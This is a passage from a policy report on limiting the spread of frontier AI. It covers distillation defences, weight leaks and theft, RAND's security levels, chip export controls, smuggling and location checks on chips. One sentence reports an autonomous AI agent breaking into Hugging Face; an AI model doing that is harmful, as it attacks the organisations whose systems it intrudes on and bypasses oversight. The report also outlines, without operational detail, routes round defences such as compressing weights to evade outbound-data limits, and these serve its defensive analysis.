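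A temporary restriction is easier to justify. If a developer gives vetted organisations a model three months before everyone else, and the vetting holds, rivals can't start collecting its answers until the wider release. The developer loses three months of wider sales, and defenders get a head start. The restriction delays copying by at most three months, and by less if rivals can reach the same level by other means.

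### Testing the effect on later models

If distillation did much to keep Chinese models close to the frontier, effective defences should make the next generations fall further behind. A threefold saving in compute brings a capability forward by about six months, according to the rough calculation in the previous section. If the new defences removed all of that benefit, the lag on private tests would grow from 6–10 months now to 12–16 months. If Beren is right that Chinese companies copy mainly because it is cheaper, the lag should grow much less.

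The models released so far don't show whether access controls can stop distillation. Moonshot first released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only weeks after the main defences arrived, and probably trained it largely on data from before then. Although it was less far behind at its release than Kimi K3 had been, this doesn't show that the defences made no difference. Distillers also keep the data they have already collected, so later releases will be informative only once developers need answers from newer models to make further progress, probably during 2027.

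Even then, a change in the average lag would be hard to interpret. A longer lag could come from a shortage of chips, and an unchanged lag could mean that distillers had moved to less protected American models. Comparing developers would help, because Alibaba appears to have relied on Claude far more heavily than Xiaomi did. Better defences should therefore slow Alibaba more, while a general shortage of chips should slow both. Evaluators could also check whether coding and agent work, which the campaigns targeted most, fall further behind than other skills. But if general reasoning carries over as much as Anthropic says, that difference may be small.

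The comparison should include Chinese models available only through an API. Otherwise a company that had merely stopped publishing its weights would seem to have fallen behind. It should also cover several releases, because the lag varies so much between open models that a single late one could easily be chance.

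## Leaks and theft of model weights

Access controls protect a closed model only while its developer has every copy of the weights. Someone who takes a copy doesn't need an account and can use the model as freely as if the developer had published it.

A model's weights, stored in one file, are the result of everything its developer spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model.

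Copying also leaves the original in place. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a country's enriched uranium and find that some is missing, but a developer still has all its weights after a theft. The only sign may be an entry in an access log or unusually heavy network traffic.

### Models that have leaked

NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, launched an anime image generator in early October 2022. Within days an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the software and weights appeared on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists soon ran the model on home computers and blended it into many later anime image models. NovelAI acknowledged the breach and kept selling its service, but it could not get the files back.

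Meta lost control of LLaMA, a family of language models, in about a week. It announced the models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan for downloading the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but the network's users fetched pieces of the files from one another, so there was no central copy to remove. A week after the leak, a programmer published free software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In July, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2.

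In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like models from the French company Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The model was a compressed copy of an older one and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own work. This can help to trace a leak but can't undo it. Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and didn't demand that they remove the files.

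RAND cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks as evidence that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already left its developer's control for good. The person who leaked Mistral's model had received the weights legitimately, and LLaMA's leaker probably had too. The leading closed models normally stay on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so these cases are poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal Claude or GPT. They do help show how fast leaked weights spread and how little the owner can then do about it.

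### The Mythos breach and later intrusions

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but nobody is known to have taken the weights. The group began using the model on the day Anthropic announced that it had offered it to about 40 companies. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, with the help of information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and they still had access when the story came out.

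An Anthropic spokesperson said the breach had not affected the company's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Anthropic had no evidence the breach extended beyond the contractor's system. The group could send requests and read the answers, which would have been enough to misuse the model or collect training data for distillation. But Anthropic still ran the model, so it could end any misuse by cutting off the group's access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA.

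David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies, which made a leak nearly inevitable. He added that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. His point about numbers is persuasive, but his claim about China is a guess. Even if it is right, it would mean only that China had access to the model, not that it had the weights.

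In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to reach Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). The agents got in through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had seen some internal data, including Slack messages and job offers, but said the researchers had not reached source code or model weights. The company also said it had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and had closed the access the same day (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).

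A company's sales records are usually much easier to reach than its most valuable files, so Cathedral's success doesn't mean that the weights were within reach. The breach is still a concern because serious intruders work in stages, and staff messages can help them with the next one. Both incidents also began with an outside supplier, whose security Anthropic doesn't fully control. And attackers may soon need fewer skilled people. The German broadcaster DW reported that an autonomous AI agent from a frontier company carried out an entire break-in at Hugging Face in July.

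### What the lack of known thefts means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. NovelAI's breach appears to be such a theft, so the finding makes most sense if it refers only to leading developers. No theft of a leading laboratory's flagship model seems to have become public in 2026 either.

How reassuring this is depends on whether we would have heard. Let p be the probability that we would have given to a theft before checking the public record, and q the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Then

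P(theft | no public report) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the probability of a theft before considering the public record, p, is 20%. Activists who steal weights in order to publish them would almost certainly be noticed, so the chance that their theft would be publicly reported, q, might be 95%. The absence of any report then cuts the probability of such a theft to about 1%. An intelligence agency would try to stay hidden, so its q might be only 10%, and the absence of a report would lower the probability only to 18%. The numbers are invented, but in this example the public record is good evidence against a theft by activists and almost none against a theft by spies.

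There are good reasons to think q is low for states. RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state also has reasons not to reveal a stolen model. Banerjee notes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that publishing it would harm the state's diplomatic relations, and that the original developer could recognise the model by a hidden response trained into it.

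Victims may also keep a theft quiet, because the news would alarm customers and investors and the law doesn't always require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes developers report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury.

The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of running distillation campaigns probably don't have the weights of the Claude models they were copying. A company with the weights could generate as many answers as it liked, along with the full probabilities for each token, and would have little reason to collect answers through thousands of false accounts. An intelligence agency could still have the weights and not have shared them.

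### RAND's five security levels

Known thefts reveal little, so RAND studied how an attacker could steal weights. It interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 methods, nearly all of which have precedents in attacks on other targets. They include exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, compromising suppliers, bribery, armed break-ins and distillation.

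The experts then rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the routes were probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may not have considered them. Strength in one area also can't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security doesn't help if an employee takes a bribe or if a second, poorly guarded copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

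For each class of attacker, RAND described the security a developer would need:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security and multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, two independent layers of defence |
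| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outbound data, protection of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Defenses that would probably stop one attack can still fail against repeated attempts. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND warns that the combined chance of success is higher when there are many. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, though not all against one company.

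The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL1 and SL2 are therefore close to settled good practice, but the top two levels are more like informed proposals that nobody has been able to test.

### How secure the laboratories are

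*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated in July 2025 that no company met SL3. If so, a capable criminal group or a single determined employee had a realistic chance of stealing a frontier model.

Anthropic's own standard was more ambitious. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's ASL-3 rules, which aim to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The rules are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, much the same attackers as SL3, and also state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. They exclude states that develop new attacks for a particular target, for which Anthropic expected to need a higher standard.

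Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has achieved the security its policy describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks. It also finds that security varies across the industry, that some developers have made no public security commitments, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

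Assessments from later in 2026 are a little more encouraging about basic security. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to research ideas and says that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures required at the lower levels. These measures protect know-how, but they overlap a good deal with those that protect weights.

Nobody claims to have reached SL5, the top level. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protection against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. In March, a non-profit task force, advised by security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI among others, published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a laboratory switch to it within six months of deciding to. It starts with buildings and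 hardware because those take years to plan. Even if all goes well, it will be two or three years before any laboratory is built to keep out the most capable states.

### Limits on outbound data

One of the more promising defences uses the fact that the weights are large and a model's answers are small. If the developer caps how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights, the shortest time in which anyone could send them out is

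time = size of the file / permitted rate

Copying a one-terabyte file out of a network takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, 12 days at a megabyte per second and 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second. A slower transfer gives monitors more days to notice the theft. If they have a 5% chance of noticing it each day, a 12-day theft goes undetected a little over half the time, and a 116-day theft is almost always caught.

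When hardware enforces the cap, it can hold even after an intruder has taken over the software, so Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit around every system that holds the weights. Staff would have to use encrypted drives to move anything that exceeds the limit. The researchers acknowledge that this could make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, which would be a considerable drawback for a company without enough computing power at any one site.

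The cap is harder to set for a model that serves the public, because it has to send a lot of data to millions of users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that the size of the weights and the predictability of the traffic help the defender, while the huge number of daily customer requests helps the attacker. An unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers can have a much tighter limit, and it is likely to be the more valuable target. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

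*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could compress model weights, so a limit on network transfers delays theft less than the original file size suggests. Such a limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, or protect copies held at another site with weaker rules. It is a good second line of defence but can't replace control over who has access.

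### Criminals, insiders and states

Good security can probably keep the weights of flagship models from most criminals. The measures at SL3 are expensive and inconvenient, but companies know how to carry them out, and the experts disagreed only about details. Criminals also have easier ways to make money than attacking a well-defended laboratory for a file they would struggle to sell.

Insiders are harder to guard against, since some employees need to work with the weights. The experts in RAND's study broadly agreed that insiders are a major risk. A developer can reduce that risk by requiring two people to approve sensitive actions and by having researchers run experiments through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Some of the experts thought the number of people authorised to access the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.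 This disagreement matters less when such software is good, because researchers who can't copy the weights are much less of a risk.

Security can delay a determined state, raise its costs and increase its risk of exposure, but no developer can count on it to prevent a theft. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against such an attacker with standard products and practices. Thiergart and colleagues consider operations involving the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. That is more than it costs to train most frontier models, but stealing one can still make sense because much of the money goes into tools and access that the state can use against other targets too, so one more theft costs far less. A state that can't get enough chips also can't train an equivalent model itself.

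Private companies may not be able to close this gap alone. They lack governments' classified intelligence on threats, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a company can vet its staff well enough without government help. If governments help, they will probably want a say in how the laboratories work, which some companies may resist.

What a thief does with the weights matters as much as who the thief is. An employee who publishes them makes the model available to every terrorist group at once, whereas a state would probably keep them to itself. SL3 would therefore provide most of the protection needed by a policy that tries to keep a fixed capability from terrorists. A policy that tries to keep a rival state from the frontier needs SL4 or SL5, which are still mostly plans. The two problems overlap somewhat, because a model stolen by a state could then leak from that state.

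Once a model is on sale, securing its weights also has only a temporary benefit. Open-weight models have recently taken about six to ten months to match closed ones on private tests, and after that a criminal can download a similar model instead of stealing one.

### What a thief still lacks

Stealing a model's weights doesn't give a state a working AI industry, because it still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run it for a whole economy. Banerjee doubts that a country such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. He suggests that another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but he isn't confident of this because open-weight models are so close behind.

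Stealing the weights also doesn't teach a thief how to build the next model. The weights reveal the architecture but little about the training methods, which RAND describes as spread across code, documents, experiments and people's heads. Without those methods, the thief has only the stolen model and whatever improvements they can make to it, while the developer continues to develop new models. But an intruder who reaches the weights has probably taken many of the training methods too, as Banerjee points out, and some of those can leak in a short conversation.

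The most valuable model to steal is an unreleased one, especially one that speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines a model that makes its owner's research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could use it to develop the methods it lacked, provided it had the chips for the experiments. Thiergart and colleagues likewise designed their standard mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research. Such a theft would matter even if an open-weight model caught up within a year, because the thief would have spent that year doing faster research.

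## Chips and data centres as a limit on who can train frontier models

The chips that frontier training requires are much easier for governments to control than software. A chip can only be in one place at a time, and an inspector can count chips and notice when some are missing. Few companies can make these chips, and a large cluster uses as much electricity as a town.

### The supply chain

AI chips are made with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, prints fine patterns by exposing the silicon several times on older machines, which is slower and spoils more chips.

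A factory then makes the processor from a design that usually belongs to another company. The processor sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Finally, a data centre operator wires thousands of finished chips together and provides power and cooling. Each stage is a chokepoint, meaning that it is hard to replace and few suppliers control it.

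| Stage | Main suppliers | China's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, the only seller of EUV machines | Unlikely to have its own advanced machines in production before 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC of Taiwan, with about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | SMIC, which can't pack transistors as densely |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (over half of sales in 2025), Samsung and Micron | Huawei and CXMT, both newcomers |
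| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD | Huawei, the largest of several designers |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, with 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others |

The data centre figure comes from Epoch AI, which put the same five companies' share at 63% in early 2024. Ownership is therefore becoming more concentrated even as AI gets cheaper.

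### What the United States restricts

In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these. A revision in October 2023 covered the slower versions too, and required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise) describes guidance in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this licence requirement. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). In January 2025 it made chip factories check their customers more carefully, because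 Chinese designers had been ordering from TSMC through front companies.

The Trump administration then relaxed some of these controls. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that its predecessor had just issued, and in December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those customers still can't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the conditions for these sales. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and total sales of a product to China can't exceed half of that product's US sales.

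Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Companies had applied for 3.4 million, according to Kommersant's *Министерство торговли США разрешило продать Китаю 879 тыс. ИИ-чипов Nvidia и AMD* (2026).

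Few of these chips reached mainland China, mainly because Beijing itself restricted imports to make Chinese companies rely less on American technology. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August and says that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended in October, which would pay for fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales or the stockpile is smaller than reported. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain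 why.

The latest change tightens the rules. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The regulations calculate a chip's TPP roughly as

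TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold. Data centres that were already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

| Sale or service | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s or weaker chips to users in China | Licence, decided case by case under the January conditions |
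| More powerful chips to China | Licence, which officials will normally refuse |
| Restricted chips to a Chinese company's site in a third country | Licence, which officials will normally refuse |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case, with an exemption for commercial recommendation systems |
| Chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has an American parent and the seller reports the sale |
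| Chips to a Chinese-owned company inside the United States | No licence |

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire expects that by the end of the year Congress will pass three measures that would strengthen export controls further. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would stop ASML from selling China its immersion lithography machines, the older kind that SMIC depends on.

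### Whether the controls bind

China would not need American chips if it could make enough of its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output, and that its flagship chip has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Since the Huawei chip is about half as fast as an H100, a year's production equals some 750,000 H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the world total at more than 15 million.

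Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Huawei can make bigger chips, but these have more defects. It can stack processors, but Nvidia will probably do so two years earlier and with better processors. It can also connect 8,192 chips into one system to make up for weak individual chips, although distant chips in a system that size exchange data more slowly. The controls on lithography machines cause much of this lag. They may prove more durable than the controls on chips, because smuggling can bring chips into a country but not the industry needed to make them.

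Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese companies' share reached 41%. The controls surely contributed to this. But when chips are scarce, a company can win a large share of the market without making many chips or good ones. Beijing's own limits on the H200 also suggest that it would have protected its chipmakers anyway.

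Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model's knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models partly because it had used less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. These admissions deserve some weight because a company that wanted the controls lifted would do better to call them useless, although a shortage is also a convenient excuse for being behind.

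The performance of Chinese models is harder to interpret. Under the formula given earlier, a developer with a tenth of the pioneer's budget reaches a given capability after log(10) / log(9) years, or about 12 and a half months. If its budget also triples every year, the delay is log(10) / log(27) years, or a little over eight months. CAISI's overall tests put two leading Chinese models six and eight months behind. This is about what one would expect if compute were the main constraint, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck. Distillation and published research also shorten the delay. The controls seem to be delaying Chinese developers by months rather than years, at least in matching models that others have already built.

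### Smuggled and rented chips

For years, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the law. According to McGuire, he couldn't or wouldn't tell the senators how many chips had been smuggled.

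Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and then borrowed billions of dollars to buy Nvidia servers. By November 2025 it had reportedly bought at least 136,000 chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

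Estimates of smuggling rely on court cases, insiders and trade statistics. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy some 95,000 chips. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Legal trade can also widen this gap. As the article explains, China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is sent first, so the gap includes any server that travels through a third country, even an ordinary one that anyone may sell to China.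 The high average price of the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is better evidence that many contain AI chips.

| Estimate | Amount | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, all smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips, but possibly as few as 10,000 or as many as several hundred thousand | Very wide range |
| Juniewicz, through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 | About $3 billion | Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons |
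| Insiders cited by Grunewald, one network | 240,000 chips worth $7.5 billion | Two unnamed people |
| Nanos and colleagues, all restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | Over 1.5 gigawatts | Rests partly on private data |

The last estimate is by far the largest. An H100 uses 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips do. The 1.5 gigawatts would therefore run about two million H100s if it counts only the chips' power, or about one million if it counts the whole data centre's. Either number is more than Huawei makes in a year. Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the controls have been roughly half as effective as intended, and the shortage Chinese developers describe exists despite these leaks.

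Chinese organisations get restricted chips in several ways. In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found Chinese universities acquiring restricted chips and traders sending them through Southeast Asia. According to financing documents that Grunewald cites and Moonshot disputes, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Chinese companies also stocked up before the rules changed. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the first controls. Researchers have found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), but such traces can't show whether the developer smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

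Prosecutors are now pursuing bigger cases. In August 2025 American authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California over tens of millions of dollars' worth of GPUs, as GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) recounts. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in a case where a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity could have seen that something was wrong, but nobody did so in time because the US government left most of the checking to companies that profit from each sale.

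The November rule already seems to be affecting rentals. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. McGuire adds that suppliers can sell chips without a licence to the American affiliates of Chinese companies, one of which had been a main supplier to Megaspeed. Closing these gaps would be simple compared with policing ports in Southeast Asia, since the data centres are under American jurisdiction.

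### Training over many sites

A developer who can't assemble one large cluster might combine many small ones. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, which requires connections far faster than the public internet. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. This cuts communication several hundredfold, but the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can waste some of the work.

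These runs are still small. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

6 × parameters × tokens

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, across three continents. They used a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, from early 2026, appears to be the largest training run over the open internet so far. It has 72 billion parameters and used about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, but still only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP.

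Big companies can spread training across sites more easily, because they can lay private fibre between them. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and Microsoft has linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for the same purpose. A government with tens of thousands of smuggled chips could also train this way and avoid building a single conspicuous facility.

Spreading a training run across data centres makes it harder for inspectors to find, but the developer still has to obtain every chip. It therefore weakens monitoring of large data centres more than it weakens limits on chip sales. The November rule partly accounts for this by counting the computing power of linked data centres together.

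### Tracking chips and customers

A government could enforce its rules better if it knew where the chips were after their sale. Location checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. The chip can be no farther away than

distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

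or 150 kilometres for each millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply arrives in two, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't speed one up.

The method has two weak points. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device respond from the approved location. More simply, a smuggler can keep the chips offline. Unless the chips are designed to shut down without regular approval, the government then learns only that they have stopped responding. Even so, 50,000 unresponsive chips would have given investigators a reason to visit Megaspeed long before the audit.

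Part of this system exists. Huang told the Senate in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, though he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling". When Nvidia first described such software in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it, which makes it much less useful for catching smugglers than for helping honest owners find lost equipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location checks compulsory. This would hurt sales by giving foreign customers a reason to distrust American hardware. China's internet regulator has already demanded answers from Nvidia about possible backdoors.

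Reporting by cloud providers is also incomplete. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it didn't finish the rule. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales require applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, and the November rule makes data centres investigate who owns their customers. Providers are well placed to monitor customers because they know how many chips each one rents and for how long, but they can't easily tell who is behind a front company. Megaspeed was itself a certified Nvidia cloud partner.

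### Large clusters and small ones

Sceptics, who say that anyone with money can get computing power, mostly have smaller clusters in mind than defenders, who say that large clusters are scarce and visible. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, a thousand H100s cost $1.8 million for a month, and many cloud companies would rent them to a plausible customer. A hundred thousand would cost $180 million, but the main difficulty would be finding a supplier, because only a few companies have that many chips in one place, and they want them for their own models or have promised them to someone else. A cluster of that size draws around 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, so its substations and cooling equipment show up in satellite images. Investigators still need sales records and inspections to learn who is using the building and what they are training.

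Chip controls can keep most countries, most companies and all terrorist groups from training a frontier model, because none of them could gather enough chips without somebody noticing. The controls can slow China down, but they haven't stopped it from training frontier models. China has its own chipmakers, a government willing to subsidise them and many ways around the rules. Even a perfectly enforced ban would leave it with the chips Huawei makes.

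They do much less to stop anyone from repeating what a frontier model could do a few years ago. If the compute needed keeps falling sixfold a year, as estimated earlier, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s and a month to train today will take fewer than 760 in about two years and nine months. That is below the November rule's threshold even for a Chinese company renting abroad. A company with no links to China or another embargoed country doesn't face that threshold, so a criminal group could set one up in Europe and rent several hundred chips without breaking any export rule.

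## Computing power needed to run a model after its weights have spread

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, but the largest open-weight models still need more than most people own. Anyone with a big enough drive can store Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026. Running it at a reasonable speed requires buying or renting a cluster of data-centre chips, and running thousands of agents at once requires a good part of a data centre. A shortage of computing power can therefore still limit some kinds of misuse after the weights have spread, but not others, because harms differ enormously in how much computing they take.

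### How many chips one copy needs

For a model to run at full speed, its weights have to be in the fast memory attached to the chips. The memory they take up is

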